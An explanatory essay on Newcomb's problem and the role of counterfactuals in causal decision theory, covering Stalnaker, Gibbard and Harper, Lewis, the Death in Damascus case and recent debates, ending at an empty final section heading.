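# Counterfactuals in Newcomb's Problem and the Meaning of Would, Could and Should

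## Newcomb's problem and the question of what would happen otherwise

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose without knowing everything that affects the outcome. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised it, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". An agent must choose between two acts after a very reliable forecaster has predicted the choice and set the payoffs based on that prediction. There is a simple argument for each act, and philosophers still disagree about which argument is sound.

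Much of the disagreement concerns counterfactuals, which are conditionals of the form "if A were the case, B would be the case". To say what the agent should do, we seem to need to know what it would get from each choice. But the forecast depends on what kind of chooser the agent is, so it is unclear whether we should hold the forecast fixed when we imagine a different choice. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory, the three main theories in the debate, give different answers.

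### The two boxes and the two arguments

Martin Gardner devoted his *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) to Nozick's restatement of the problem. It involves a being, the Predictor, that can predict people's choices. Nozick suggests imagining it as a graduate student from another planet who measures the agent's brain to check a theory of human psychology. The Predictor has already predicted many choices correctly, including other people's choices in this same situation, and the agent has enormous confidence in it.

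The agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The Predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing. It left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing, or if it foresaw that the agent would let a random event, such as a coin toss, decide. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses, and the agent knows all of this.

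| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

(Nozick's restatement says only that the first box contains $1,000. The transparent box belongs to the version that is now usual, which Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, also use. Nothing turns on it, except that a visible $1,000 is harder to walk away from.)

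The argument for two-boxing compares the two rows of the table one column at a time. The opaque box already either contains the million or doesn't. If it does, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it doesn't, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in both cases, so it *dominates* one-boxing, which is decision theorists' term for doing better in every possible state of the world. Nozick illustrates this with a version in which the far side of the opaque box is transparent and someone has stared into it for a week before the agent arrives. Whatever that person sees, she can tell that the agent will leave with $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

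The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. In Leslie (1991), the narrator has faced the choice twenty thousand times, often deciding at the last moment and as randomly as he could, and the prediction has been right every time. He found a million dollars whenever he took the opaque box alone, and whenever he took both boxes he found a note explaining that the opaque box was empty because he was going to take both. Given that history, it would be odd to expect anything but $1,000 from two-boxing or anything but $1,000,000 from one-boxing.

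One-boxers average more even when the Predictor is far from perfect. If the Predictor is right 60% of the time about both kinds of people, one-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000. Many of Gardner's readers worked out that the two choices break even at an accuracy of 50.05%.

Some of those readers took the case for two-boxing as an attempt to outwit the Predictor, and objected that the Predictor would have predicted this. Nozick replies that this is too simple. The committed two-boxer fully expects to find the opaque box empty and go home with $1,000. She still thinks taking both boxes is best, because an empty box plus $1,000 is better than an empty box alone.

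In 1969 Nozick wrote that almost everyone finds the answer obvious and that people divide almost evenly over what it is. The first 148 letters to *Scientific American* favored one-boxing over two-boxing by 89 to 37, while five recommended some form of cheating and 17 rejected the problem as impossible or contradictory. Professional philosophers lean slightly toward two-boxing. In a 2020 survey, cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes, 31.2% chose one, and the remaining 29.8% gave neither answer.

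Nozick thought the dominance argument survives, mainly because of a parallel case. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and any child of S will have it too; T did not carry the gene. The same gene also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but he notices that choosing the academic life would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young. So he takes up baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice affects what he should believe about who his father is, but not who his father is. On Nozick's view, the agent who leaves $1,000 on the table makes a similar mistake about the contents of the opaque box.

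The parallel gives some support, but Nozick does not claim that it settles the matter. An easy case that resembles a hard one doesn't show how to decide the hard one, since whatever makes it hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who offers the parallel must therefore explain why Newcomb's problem seems less clear. The same goes for one-boxers who say the problem is equivalent to one in which the agent moves first and in the open.

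William Bamberger, an economist at Wayne State University, complained in a letter that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they ought to compare the alternative payoffs open to a single person. Nozick replied that the dispute is about exactly those payoffs, because it concerns what the same person would have received by making the other choice.

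### From "should" to "would" and "could"

In 2009 Anna Salamon proposed that Newcomb's problem comes down to the question of what would happen otherwise. In her example, people commonly take "Joe should take one box" to mean "if Joe were to take one box, he would make more money". But suppose that Joe is a deterministic physical system, so that his present state and surroundings settle what he will do, and that he is about to take both boxes. Then there is no moment at which this Joe, with exactly this past, might choose either option. To find out what he "would" have earned by one-boxing, we have to imagine changing something in the world so that he one-boxes, and then see how much money he gets. Salamon identifies two obvious things to change.

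One way to construct the counterfactual is to change only Joe's act, after the Predictor has left, and keep the prediction and the contents of the boxes fixed. The million is then equally likely to be there whether Joe takes one box or two. If that probability is 70%, his expected payoff is $701,000 from two-boxing and $700,000 from one-boxing. Two-boxing has the same $1,000 advantage at any other probability.

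Alternatively, one could change Joe's act and the prediction together. Salamon treats this as equivalent to altering Joe's brain early enough for the Predictor to detect the change. If the Predictor is accurate, Joe gets $1,000,000 in the altered world where he one-boxes and $1,000 in the one where he two-boxes, so he does better by one-boxing.

Salamon concludes that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about which alteration the word "should" refers to. Two-boxers can accept this framing. Wolfgang Schwarz, who thinks two-boxing is clearly right, says much the same in *Why would you do that?*, where he describes evaluating an act by asking how good the world would be if one were to choose it. Still, the framing is not quite neutral. An evidential decision theorist can decline to alter anything and ask only what to expect on learning that Joe took one box. There are also many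 more than two ways to get Joe to leave with a single box. For example, he might trip and drop the other one. That alteration seems irrelevant because it bypasses Joe's choice, so deciding which alterations to consider already requires some view of what a choice is.

Salamon also introduced the term *could/would/should algorithm* for the kind of agent for which these questions arise. Such an algorithm chooses by listing alternatives (what it "could" do), estimating the payoff it "would" get from each, and taking the one with the highest estimate (what it "should" do). A chess program that lists the legal moves, scores the position after each and plays the best is an example. A thermostat is not, because it switches the heating on without comparing that with anything else. Salamon asked whether someone building an artificial agent ought to build it this way and, if so, how the agent should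 compute its "woulds".

The definition is deliberately broad. A could/would/should algorithm can use any list of acts and any numbers, even silly ones. So the definition does not explain why such algorithms are useful or determine what they do in Newcomb's problem. Two of them might list the same two acts, value money identically and take the act with the higher score, yet choose differently because they compute their "woulds" differently. The one that changes only the act takes both boxes, while the one that also changes the prediction takes one.

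If Joe is deterministic and will in fact take both boxes, then an estimate of what he would get by one-boxing is about a case that his own makeup rules out. Joe doesn't yet know which act he will perform, so as far as he can tell neither is ruled out, which helps explain why he can deliberate at all. But this uncertainty doesn't tell him what he would get by one-boxing. To estimate that, he still has to combine the supposition that he one-boxes with his other beliefs, including many about the Predictor.

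### Credence and expected utility

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain is about as likely as not has a credence of roughly 0.5 in rain. A *utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if the agent performs the act. For example, a raffle ticket with a one in ten chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5, and it is worth $5 to an agent for whom each extra dollar adds the same utility.

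The phrase "if the agent performs the act" is an important part of that definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that he will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort either way, so he should not study. His argument has the same form as the argument for two-boxing, and it is plainly bad, because studying makes passing more likely. Suppose that passing adds 10 to his utility, studying subtracts 1, and his chance of passing is 0.9 if he studies and 0.4 if he does not. Then studying has an expected utility of 8 and not studying has 4.

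Dominance reasoning is therefore reliable only when the states of the world are suitably independent of the act. Two-boxers and one-boxers can agree on that but differ over which kind of independence matters. The contents of the opaque box do not depend causally on what Joe does now, but they are strongly correlated with it.

### Conditionals and the nearest world

English has two kinds of "if" sentence that are easy to run together. The standard pair, here as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives it, is about the assassination of President Kennedy:

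- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

The sentence with "did" is an *indicative* conditional, and anyone who knows that Kennedy was assassinated should accept it. The sentence with "would have" is a *counterfactual*, and anyone who thinks that Oswald acted alone should reject it. (Philosophers usually credit the pair to Ernest Adams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Adams's own sentences in 1970 were slightly different and concerned whether Kennedy would be alive today.)

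The same contrast appears in Newcomb's problem. Someone who trusts the Predictor and doesn't know how things went for Joe should be confident that *if Joe took one box, the opaque box had a million dollars in it*. Both parties can accept that, but they disagree about whether, given that Joe in fact took both boxes and found the opaque one empty, *it would have had a million dollars in it if he had taken one*.

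Philosophers write the counterfactual "if A were the case, B would be the case" as A □→ B. Despite the name, A can be true. A doctor might say "if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now" as evidence that Jones did take arsenic. This matters for deliberation because the agent compares two counterfactuals and will make the "if" clause of one of them true.

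The most popular account among philosophers of when a counterfactual is true is still the one that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed at about the same time, in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It uses the idea of a *possible world*, a complete way that things might have been. A □→ B is true when B holds in the nearest worlds where A holds, and the nearest worlds are those most like the actual one. (If A holds in no possible world, the counterfactual counts as true by default.) Suppose nobody strikes a certain dry match. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true, because a world where I strike the match and it lights differs less from ours than one where I strike it and the room has no oxygen. The account also explains why adding information to the "if" clause can make a true counterfactual false. "If I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit"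 is false, because the nearest worlds where its "if" clause holds are more remote ones, in which the match doesn't light.

Whether a counterfactual is true then depends on which similarities count. Nelson Goodman had raised this difficulty in 1947. When we suppose that someone struck the match, we keep the oxygen and the dryness and give up the fact that the match stayed unlit, but it is hard to state a rule for what to keep that does not itself rely on counterfactuals. What we keep also depends partly on context. W. V. Quine observed that if Julius Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, we could say that he would have used the atom bomb, or equally well that he would have used catapults, depending on whether we hold fixed his ruthlessness or his knowledge of weapons.

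Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty as the Caesar case. Suppose Joe took both boxes and the opaque box was empty. On the nearest-world account, what would have happened if he had taken only the opaque box depends on which world is nearest among those where he did. In one candidate, the past is the same, the box is empty, and the Predictor has made a rare mistake. In another, the Predictor is right as usual and the box holds a million, but something in the past was different. Which world is nearer depends on what kind of resemblance matters, and the account leaves that open, so neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to the account alone.

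### Evidence, causes and interventions

The two sides are also separated by the distinction between a conditional probability and the probability of a conditional. The *conditional probability* of B given A, P(B | A), is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of A. It measures how strongly A supports B as evidence. The *probability of a conditional*, P(A □→ B), is the agent's credence that B would be the case if A were.

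Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. Before any toss, one's credence that the second toss will land heads is 0.5. Conditional on the first toss landing heads, it is 0.82, because a first head suggests that the coin favours heads. Yet the first toss has no effect on the second. If one placed the coin on the table heads up and called that the first toss, one's credence about the second would stay at 0.5. Everyone agrees that in Newcomb's problem the conditional probability that the box is full, given that Joe one-boxes, is high. Whether it is also probable that the box would be full if Joe were to one-box is a separate question, and anyone who holds the prediction constant will deny that Joe's choice makes any difference to whether the box is full.

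Placing the coin by hand is a simple case of what Judea Pearl and other theorists of causation call an *intervention*. They represent a situation as a *causal graph*, which has a variable for each relevant fact and an arrow from each cause to its effects. An equation gives the value of each variable in terms of its causes. To intervene on a variable, one deletes the arrows that lead into it, sets its value, and recalculates the variables downstream. All other variables keep their values. Air pressure, for example, affects both the barometer and the weather, but pushing the barometer's needle to "storm" with a finger breaks its link to the pressure and brings no rain. On the interventionist account of counterfactuals, A □→ B is true when B holds after an intervention that makes A true. This account needs no general measure of resemblance between worlds, although philosophers still debate whether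 its equations can be interpreted without relying on counterfactuals.

In the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the state of Joe's brain at the time of the scan causes both the prediction and his act. The prediction determines the contents of the opaque box, and his earnings depend on those contents and his act. Salamon's two alterations can be treated as interventions on this graph, which lets us calculate their results. If Joe is a two-boxer, the box is empty and he gets $1,000. An intervention on his act cuts the link from his brain state to his act and makes him one-box. The act doesn't affect the prediction, so the box remains empty and Joe gets nothing. An intervention on his brain state changes the prediction, the contents and the act, so Joe gets $1,000,000.

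The graph seems to support two-boxing. Taking one box is an act, so when we ask what would happen if Joe *took one box*, the act seems to be the variable to set. A one-boxer who wants to keep the method has to argue that, in deciding, Joe sets an earlier variable, on which both his act and the Predictor's forecast depend.

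## How causal decision theory holds the prediction fixed

According to causal decision theory (CDT), the right way to imagine Joe choosing differently is to intervene on his act, which leaves the Predictor's forecast unchanged. CDT holds that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, and the contents of the opaque box are not a consequence of anything Joe does now. The theory grew out of attempts in the 1970s to make this idea precise, the earliest of which used counterfactuals.

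### Stalnaker's letter to Lewis

When Robert Stalnaker came across Newcomb's problem in 1972, he thought that taking both boxes was the only rational choice unless causes can work backwards in time. That seemed to conflict with the rule of maximizing expected utility. In *Letter to David Lewis*, written that May, Stalnaker (1980) suggested that the conflict comes from using the wrong probabilities.

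The usual formula weights each possible outcome by its probability conditional on the act, P(S | A). Stalnaker proposed using the probability of a conditional instead, P(A □→ S), because a deliberating agent compares what will happen if it does one thing with what would happen if it did another. An act may be evidence for a state it does nothing to bring about, but Stalnaker wrote that only an ostrich would count such evidence as a reason to perform the act.

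Fusco gives an everyday example in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*. Going to a therapist is evidence of anxiety, but that is no reason to stay away, because the visit doesn't cause the anxiety.

Stalnaker accepted that once Joe has taken both boxes, he should bet that he won't get the million, and that if he had taken one box, he should have bet that he would get it. This may sound odd, but it gives Joe no reason to wish he had chosen differently. According to Stalnaker, a different choice would have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts. One-boxers who think the box would have been full will disagree.

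The proposal also covers acts that are partly causes and partly symptoms. Stalnaker imagined a man deciding whether to smoke who thinks two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer are equally likely. The first is that smoking causes cancer. The second is that a genetic disposition to cancer tends to accompany a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. The man can't tell whether he has that temperament.

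To apply the formula, suppose that 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer. The man thinks there is a one in three chance that he will smoke, and he has a credence of one half that smoking does any harm. If smoking is the cause, it would raise his risk from 5% to 20%. If the genes are responsible, his risk is 10% whatever he does. So the probability that he would get cancer is 15% if he were to smoke and 7.5% if he were not. The gap is half as large as in the raw statistics, which is reasonable given his credence.

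### Gibbard and Harper's calculation

Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Stalnaker's idea in a 1978 paper, "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility". They called the quantity that uses conditional probabilities the *value* of an act, and the quantity that uses counterfactuals its *utility*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, value measures how auspicious an act is, meaning how good it would be to learn that one had done it. Utility measures how effectively the act promotes the agent's goals. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent maximizes utility:

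U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · u(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O. P is the agent's credence, and u(O) is how much the agent values O.

The result depends on how one reads the counterfactuals. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, considers an agent who faces a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Many people can hear both of these as true:

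- If you had taken one box, the Predictor would have forecast one-boxing, and you would have got $1,000,000.
- If you had taken one box, the Predictor would still have forecast two-boxing, and you would have got nothing.

The sentence about the million is a *backtracking counterfactual*, in which a different choice implies a different earlier history. Causal decision theorists need the other reading, in which everything stays fixed except the choice and what it causally influences.

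On that reading, Joe's choice makes no difference to whether the opaque box is full. So "if Joe were to take one box, the opaque box would be full" is true exactly when the box is in fact full, and the same goes for "if Joe were to take both boxes, the opaque box would be full". Both counterfactuals must therefore have the same probability as the claim that the million is there. If we call that probability q and count one unit of utility per dollar, we get:

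U(one-boxing) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q

U(two-boxing) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

As in Salamon's calculation, two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever q is. The Predictor's reliability still matters because it affects q. If Joe is nearly sure that he will take both boxes, he should be nearly sure that the opaque one is empty, so he expects about $1,000 from two-boxing and about nothing from one-boxing. If he is nearly sure that he will take only the opaque box, both figures rise by about $1,000,000. Armendt (2019) points out in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that such an agent can settle on two-boxing without trouble. The surer he becomes that he will take both boxes, the surer he becomes that the opaque box is empty, but one-boxing never looks better than two-boxing.

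Causal decision theorists consider dominance reasoning safe when the states are *causally* independent of the acts. It is therefore safe in Newcomb's problem, where the choice can't affect the contents of the opaque box, but not in the student's case, where the act can affect the exam result.

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes even if the Predictor is infallible. Some people think one-boxing is then plainly rational, because the choice is between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a one-boxer is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both boxes. Both can be true because q drops out of the comparison even when it is 1. However, the causal theorist must then say that the one-boxer would have left with $1,001,000, which nobody who faces an infallible Predictor ever does.

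### A friend who can see into the box

The calculation assumes the causal reading. In one argument for that reading, Joe imagines a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants him to make as much money as possible. Whatever she sees, she will want him to take both boxes, because that gets him $1,000 more. Joe can't hear her, but he knows what she would advise. She shares his goals and knows everything he knows and more, so it would be strange for him to do the opposite.

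This argument adds to Nozick's onlooker example the principle that you should do what you know a better-informed person with your interests would tell you to do. It also makes the backtracking reading look less attractive as a guide to action. A friend who can see that the box is empty has no hope that Joe will find a million in it if he leaves the $1,000, even if there is perhaps a sense in which the box would have been full if Joe had been going to take only one box.

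The principle about advice has exceptions. Suppose a student's friend could see tomorrow's exam results in a crystal ball. Whether she saw a pass or a fail, she might tell him not to waste his evening studying. He would be foolish to conclude that he shouldn't study, because the result she sees may depend on whether he does.

A causal theorist can answer that the friend behind the boxes is different because what she sees doesn't depend causally on Joe's choice. That is true, but the answer assumes that causal independence makes her advice worth following. A one-boxer can reply that her advice, like the crystal-ball reader's, is suspect because what she sees is connected with what Joe will do. The example makes that reply less plausible, since it is much harder to believe that Joe should disregard someone who can see the money. But it doesn't prove the causal theorist's principle from premises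 everyone accepts.

### Dependency hypotheses and interventions

Gibbard and Harper's formula assumes that, for each act, there is a definite outcome that would result from it. This assumption can fail when the outcome depends on chance. Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you don't take the bet and nobody tosses the coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. Then "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false. If you are sure that both are false, they get no weight in the sum, so the formula gives the bet a utility of zero, the same as losing nothing, even though taking it guarantees a loss of at least $99.

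David Lewis's 1981 paper "Causal Decision Theory" offers a more general formula. A *dependency hypothesis* is a full specification of how what the agent cares about depends causally on its present acts. The agent may not know which one is true, but it can't affect which one is true. Lewis therefore weights each hypothesis K by the agent's plain credence in it:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A & K)

V(A & K) is the value the agent expects if it performs A and K is true. Two hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. Under the first, Joe would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. Under the second, he would get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. Joe's credence is q in the first hypothesis and 1 − q in the second, so the result is the same as before.

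Lewis allowed dependency hypotheses to specify chances, which solves the problem with the coin. If you took the bet, the coin would have an even chance of landing heads, and you should expect to lose $99.50. The earlier formula relies on the principle that either "it would land heads" or "it would land tails" must be true. Fusco notes that Lewis considered the objection from chance decisive against this principle.

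James Joyce went further and doubted that there is always a definite chance. For example, he thinks no fact settles the objective chance that, if you had one more child than you will ever actually have, she would become a dentist. He and Jordan Howard Sobel used a method called *imaging*, which moves the agent's credence in each possible world to worlds where the agent performs the act. If it is not settled how things would go, the method spreads that credence over several worlds.

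Other theorists state CDT in terms of interventions. Instead of P(A □→ O) they use P(O | do(A)), the probability of O after an intervention that sets the agent's act to A:

U(A) = Σ P(O | do(A)) · u(O)

Intervening on Joe's act doesn't change the forecast, so the probability that the box is full remains q whichever act we set. As Gallow notes, causal decision theorists explicitly stipulate that their counterfactuals hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence. They therefore don't need to show that ordinary English "would" sentences always work this way.

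These versions often agree. Gibbard and Harper's formula matches Lewis's if each act would lead to a definite outcome, each outcome consists of an act and a state of the world, and the outcomes include everything the agent cares about. A dependency hypothesis is then a list of counterfactuals, one for each act. The interventionist formula gives the same answer if its graph has arrows from the choice to exactly the things that would vary with it. Gallow's equivalence proofs for chancy cases also require that the agent has no special evidence about the future, such as a glimpse of how a coin will land.

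Newcomb's problem, as usually described, meets these conditions, so all three formulas recommend two-boxing. Lewis thought causal decision theorists differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls thinking that this view understated their differences and writing a paper in 1982 that contrasted Lewis's theory with Sobel's.

### A walk in the rain

*An argument against some causal decision theories*, by Schwarz, gives an example in which the choice of formula matters. You want to go for a walk, but only if it's dry. It is raining heavily, so you have almost decided to stay in, and you think there is a one in five chance that you will go. A dry walk has a utility of 5 and a wet one −5. Staying in has a utility of 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Clearly you should stay in. Gibbard and Harper's formula gives that result if you use the states "it rains"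 and "it doesn't rain".

But suppose you describe the dry state in a more roundabout way:

*Either it doesn't rain, or I go for a walk if and only if I don't actually go for a walk.*

The second half sounds like a contradiction, since it can't be true that you go for a walk if and only if you don't. The whole sentence is therefore logically equivalent to "it doesn't rain", so going for a walk in this state should still have a utility of 5.

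Inside a counterfactual, however, the word "actually" refers back to the real world. Suppose you in fact stay in. If you were to go for a walk, you would be doing something you don't actually do, so the second half of the sentence would be true. So "if I were to go for a walk, the dry state (as redescribed) would hold" is true whenever you in fact stay in, which you think is 80% likely. The utility of going for a walk is therefore at least 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3, while the utility of staying in is at most 1. By this calculation, you should go for a walk in the pouring rain.

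Once you start to think that you will go, the calculation favours walking less. The two options come out equal when your probability of going is slightly below one half, but you shouldn't be undecided between them at all. Schwarz concludes that the formula's advice depends on how we pick out the states, even when the descriptions are equivalent.

One possible reply is to keep the states outside the counterfactuals, as Lewis's general formula allows. If we treat the weather itself as the thing that is beyond your influence, we multiply your credence in rain by the value of walking in the rain, and your credence in the dry state by the value of walking in that state. Redescribing the dry state changes neither its probability nor its value. A related result, which Gallow proves for this formula, is that the utility of an act stays the same if we divide the hypotheses more finely. (This holds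 if, in both divisions, each hypothesis together with an act fixes the chances, and the agent's credences match those chances.)

This doesn't remove every problem, because Lewis went on to spell out dependency hypotheses as counterfactuals. Anyone who does that needs to restrict which states can appear in them, or Schwarz's redescription could be used again. Imaging offers another way out, because it lets us assign utilities directly to possible worlds. The nearest world where you go for a walk is one where you get wet, however we describe it. On either reply, the fault lies in how the formula combines counterfactuals with descriptions of states. The example gives no reason to think that the weather, or the Predictor's forecast, would have been different if the agent had acted differently.

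### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper themselves introduced a more troubling case. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

Now suppose the man knows how this works. Death follows an appointment book that Death wrote weeks ago, using highly reliable predictions of where people will be. The man will die if the book lists the city he chooses, and otherwise he will live. Should he stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo?

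Suppose that living has a utility of 1 and dying 0, and that the predictions are right 90% of the time for either city. The man's credence that the book says Aleppo then depends on how confident he is that he will go there.

| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Credence that the book says Aleppo | Utility of staying in Damascus | Utility of going to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 0.26 | 0.74 |
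| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.74 | 0.26 |

CDT still holds the prediction fixed here, since what is written in the book would be the same whichever city the man went to. But his credence about what is written there changes as he becomes surer of his own choice. In Newcomb's problem, this kind of change affects both options equally, so two-boxing stays ahead. In the Damascus case, it reverses the ranking, so whichever city the man is inclined to choose, the other looks better.

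Brian Skyrms and others respond by treating deliberation as a process that takes time, and Armendt defends a version of this response. On this view, a rational choice should take account of all the agent's relevant beliefs when it chooses, including beliefs about what it is likely to do. When the man notices that Aleppo looks better, he should become more confident that he will go there, revise his credence about the book, and calculate again. Under plausible assumptions, he reaches an equilibrium where his credence in each act is 50% and both look equally good. He then has no reason to revise his beliefs further and can pick either city.

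The equilibrium needn't be at 50%. Reed Richter discussed a variant with a small incentive not to travel. If the journey costs 0.1 units of utility in the example above, the two options have equal expected utility when the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo is about 44%. This cost doesn't settle the choice in favor of staying, because if he were certain that he would stay, he would expect a utility of 0.1 from staying and 0.8 from going.

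Harper suggested that the man could let a coin decide. If he is going to toss a fair coin, he has no reason to prefer one city to the other, so the plan doesn't undermine itself in the way that a plan to go to a particular city does. This only works if he can randomize safely. Paul Weirich described a version in which Death would know that the man had used a coin and would find him wherever he went. (Nozick's Predictor, who leaves the opaque box empty for people who toss coins, discourages randomizing in a similar way.)

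It is also unclear what the man should do after he reaches equilibrium. Schwarz, who is sympathetic to the deliberational approach, says he isn't sure. Skyrms's model sometimes seems to be only about the man's credences. On that reading, it requires him to think each act equally likely, but not to be in a special state of indecision that some chancy process then resolves.

Arif Ahmed uses this gap to construct a counterexample to CDT in "Dicing with Death" (2014). Suppose a merchant offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin that even Death can't predict and let it decide where the man goes. With the coin, he has a 50% chance of surviving. If he picks a city himself and Death is 90% accurate, his chance is 10%. The coin seems worth the fee. But if the man thinks the book is equally likely to list either city, CDT gives each city a utility of 0.5, which is higher than the coin's utility of 0.5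 minus the fee.

In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz replies that this ignores how the man's beliefs change as he deliberates. If he becomes inclined to stay in Damascus, he should think Death is more likely to be there, which makes Aleppo look better. So he can't rationally resolve to stay, and for the same reason he can't rationally resolve to go to Aleppo. The only equilibrium seems to be one where he is exactly undecided between the cities and certain that he won't use the coin. CDT therefore doesn't recommend settling on either city. But the man still turns down the coin, and if Death can predict how his indecision will end, the man will probably die.

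Andy Egan's 2007 example of Mary raises a related worry. Mary would like to shoot her rival, but only if she will hit him. A brain lesion causes people both to attempt murder and to miss. At first Mary thinks she probably won't shoot and so probably lacks the lesion, which makes her confident that she would hit if she did shoot. CDT therefore favours shooting. Egan objects that shooting is irrational, because most people who shoot have the lesion and miss. Armendt replies that as soon as Mary becomes inclined to shoot, she should conclude that she probably has the lesion and would miss, and CDT then tells her not to shoot. He thinks Egan applies CDT's advice for Mary's initial beliefs to a later time, when her beliefs have changed.

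Perhaps Mary should take a shortcut and evaluate shooting by asking how likely it is that she *would* hit, given that she *does* shoot. Fusco draws attention to a result from Gibbard and Harper's paper that makes this difficult for a causal theorist. If A is true, then A □→ S is true exactly when S is. It follows that:

P(A □→ S | A) = P((A □→ S) & A) / P(A) = P(S & A) / P(A) = P(S | A)

If we conditionalize on the act, the probability of the counterfactual becomes an ordinary conditional probability. In Newcomb's problem, this shortcut would have Joe assess one-boxing with a high probability that the million is there and two-boxing with a low one, so he would take one box. Fusco shows that much the same happens in Lewis's version with chances. A causal decision theorist can therefore let Joe update on what he expects to do, but Joe must then use the same updated q for both acts.

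### Causation or counterfactual dependence

Some of the formulas above use counterfactuals and others use causation. In "Counterfactual Decision Theory" (2023), Brian Hedden argues that the difference matters and that we should prefer counterfactuals. He favors Gibbard and Harper's theory, which he distinguishes from causal decision theory "properly so-called".

In one of his examples, you want a window broken, and someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will knock the other one away and break the window instead, but throwing takes some effort. Throwing is pointless, because the window would break anyway. Yet your throw would cause the window to break, so if you should do what causes good results, you seem to have a reason to throw.

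Gallow agrees that you shouldn't throw, but says every version of CDT already implies this. He distinguishes *token causation*, the relation between your throw and the breaking of the window, from *causal influence*, the relation between whether you throw and whether the window breaks. Your throw would cause the breaking, and you would be responsible for it, but you have no influence over *whether* the window breaks. Gallow argues that CDT is about influence, although its founders sometimes misleadingly described it in terms of effects.

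Hedden also objects that CDT ignores the value of the act itself. Suppose that you enjoy walks, and that you will have either cake or jello for dinner whatever you do. Going for a walk doesn't cause itself, so a theory that considers only what your act causes would give you no credit for the walk. Gallow replies that Lewis's formula uses the value of an act *together with* a dependency hypothesis. If a walk and cake are each worth 2 and the two desserts are equally likely, going for a walk has a utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3, and staying at home has a utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. (Hedden's remaining objection concerns a bet on whether the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature determine your choice.)

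Gallow's replies to these two examples seem right, and they leave little practical disagreement about the examples. He also makes a good case that most founders of CDT used counterfactuals from the start. They preferred the name "causal" partly because it let them work together without agreeing on what causal influence is.

Accounts differ on whether counterfactuals or causal influence is more basic. Lewis explained causal dependence in terms of counterfactuals. Roughly, one event depends causally on a second, distinct event if the first would have been more likely had the second happened than had it not. Someone who takes this approach can't infer from Joe's lack of influence over the forecast that the forecast would have been the same. They first have to show that the relevant counterfactuals don't backtrack. Skyrms and the interventionists start from causal influence and choose their counterfactuals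 to fit. For them it follows immediately that the forecast stays fixed, but they need to explain why Joe should use these counterfactuals to decide what to do.

Gallow thinks that causal counterfactuals, by definition, hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence. If someone persuaded him that, in this causal sense, the laws of nature would have been different had he chosen differently, he would conclude that his choice influences the laws. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks the forecast would have been different in this sense had Joe chosen differently must say that Joe's choice influences the forecast, even though the Predictor made it earlier. Most one-boxers don't want to say that, but they can instead deny that the causal sense of "would" is the one that matters for Joe's choice.

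## Counterfactuals that run back to the prediction

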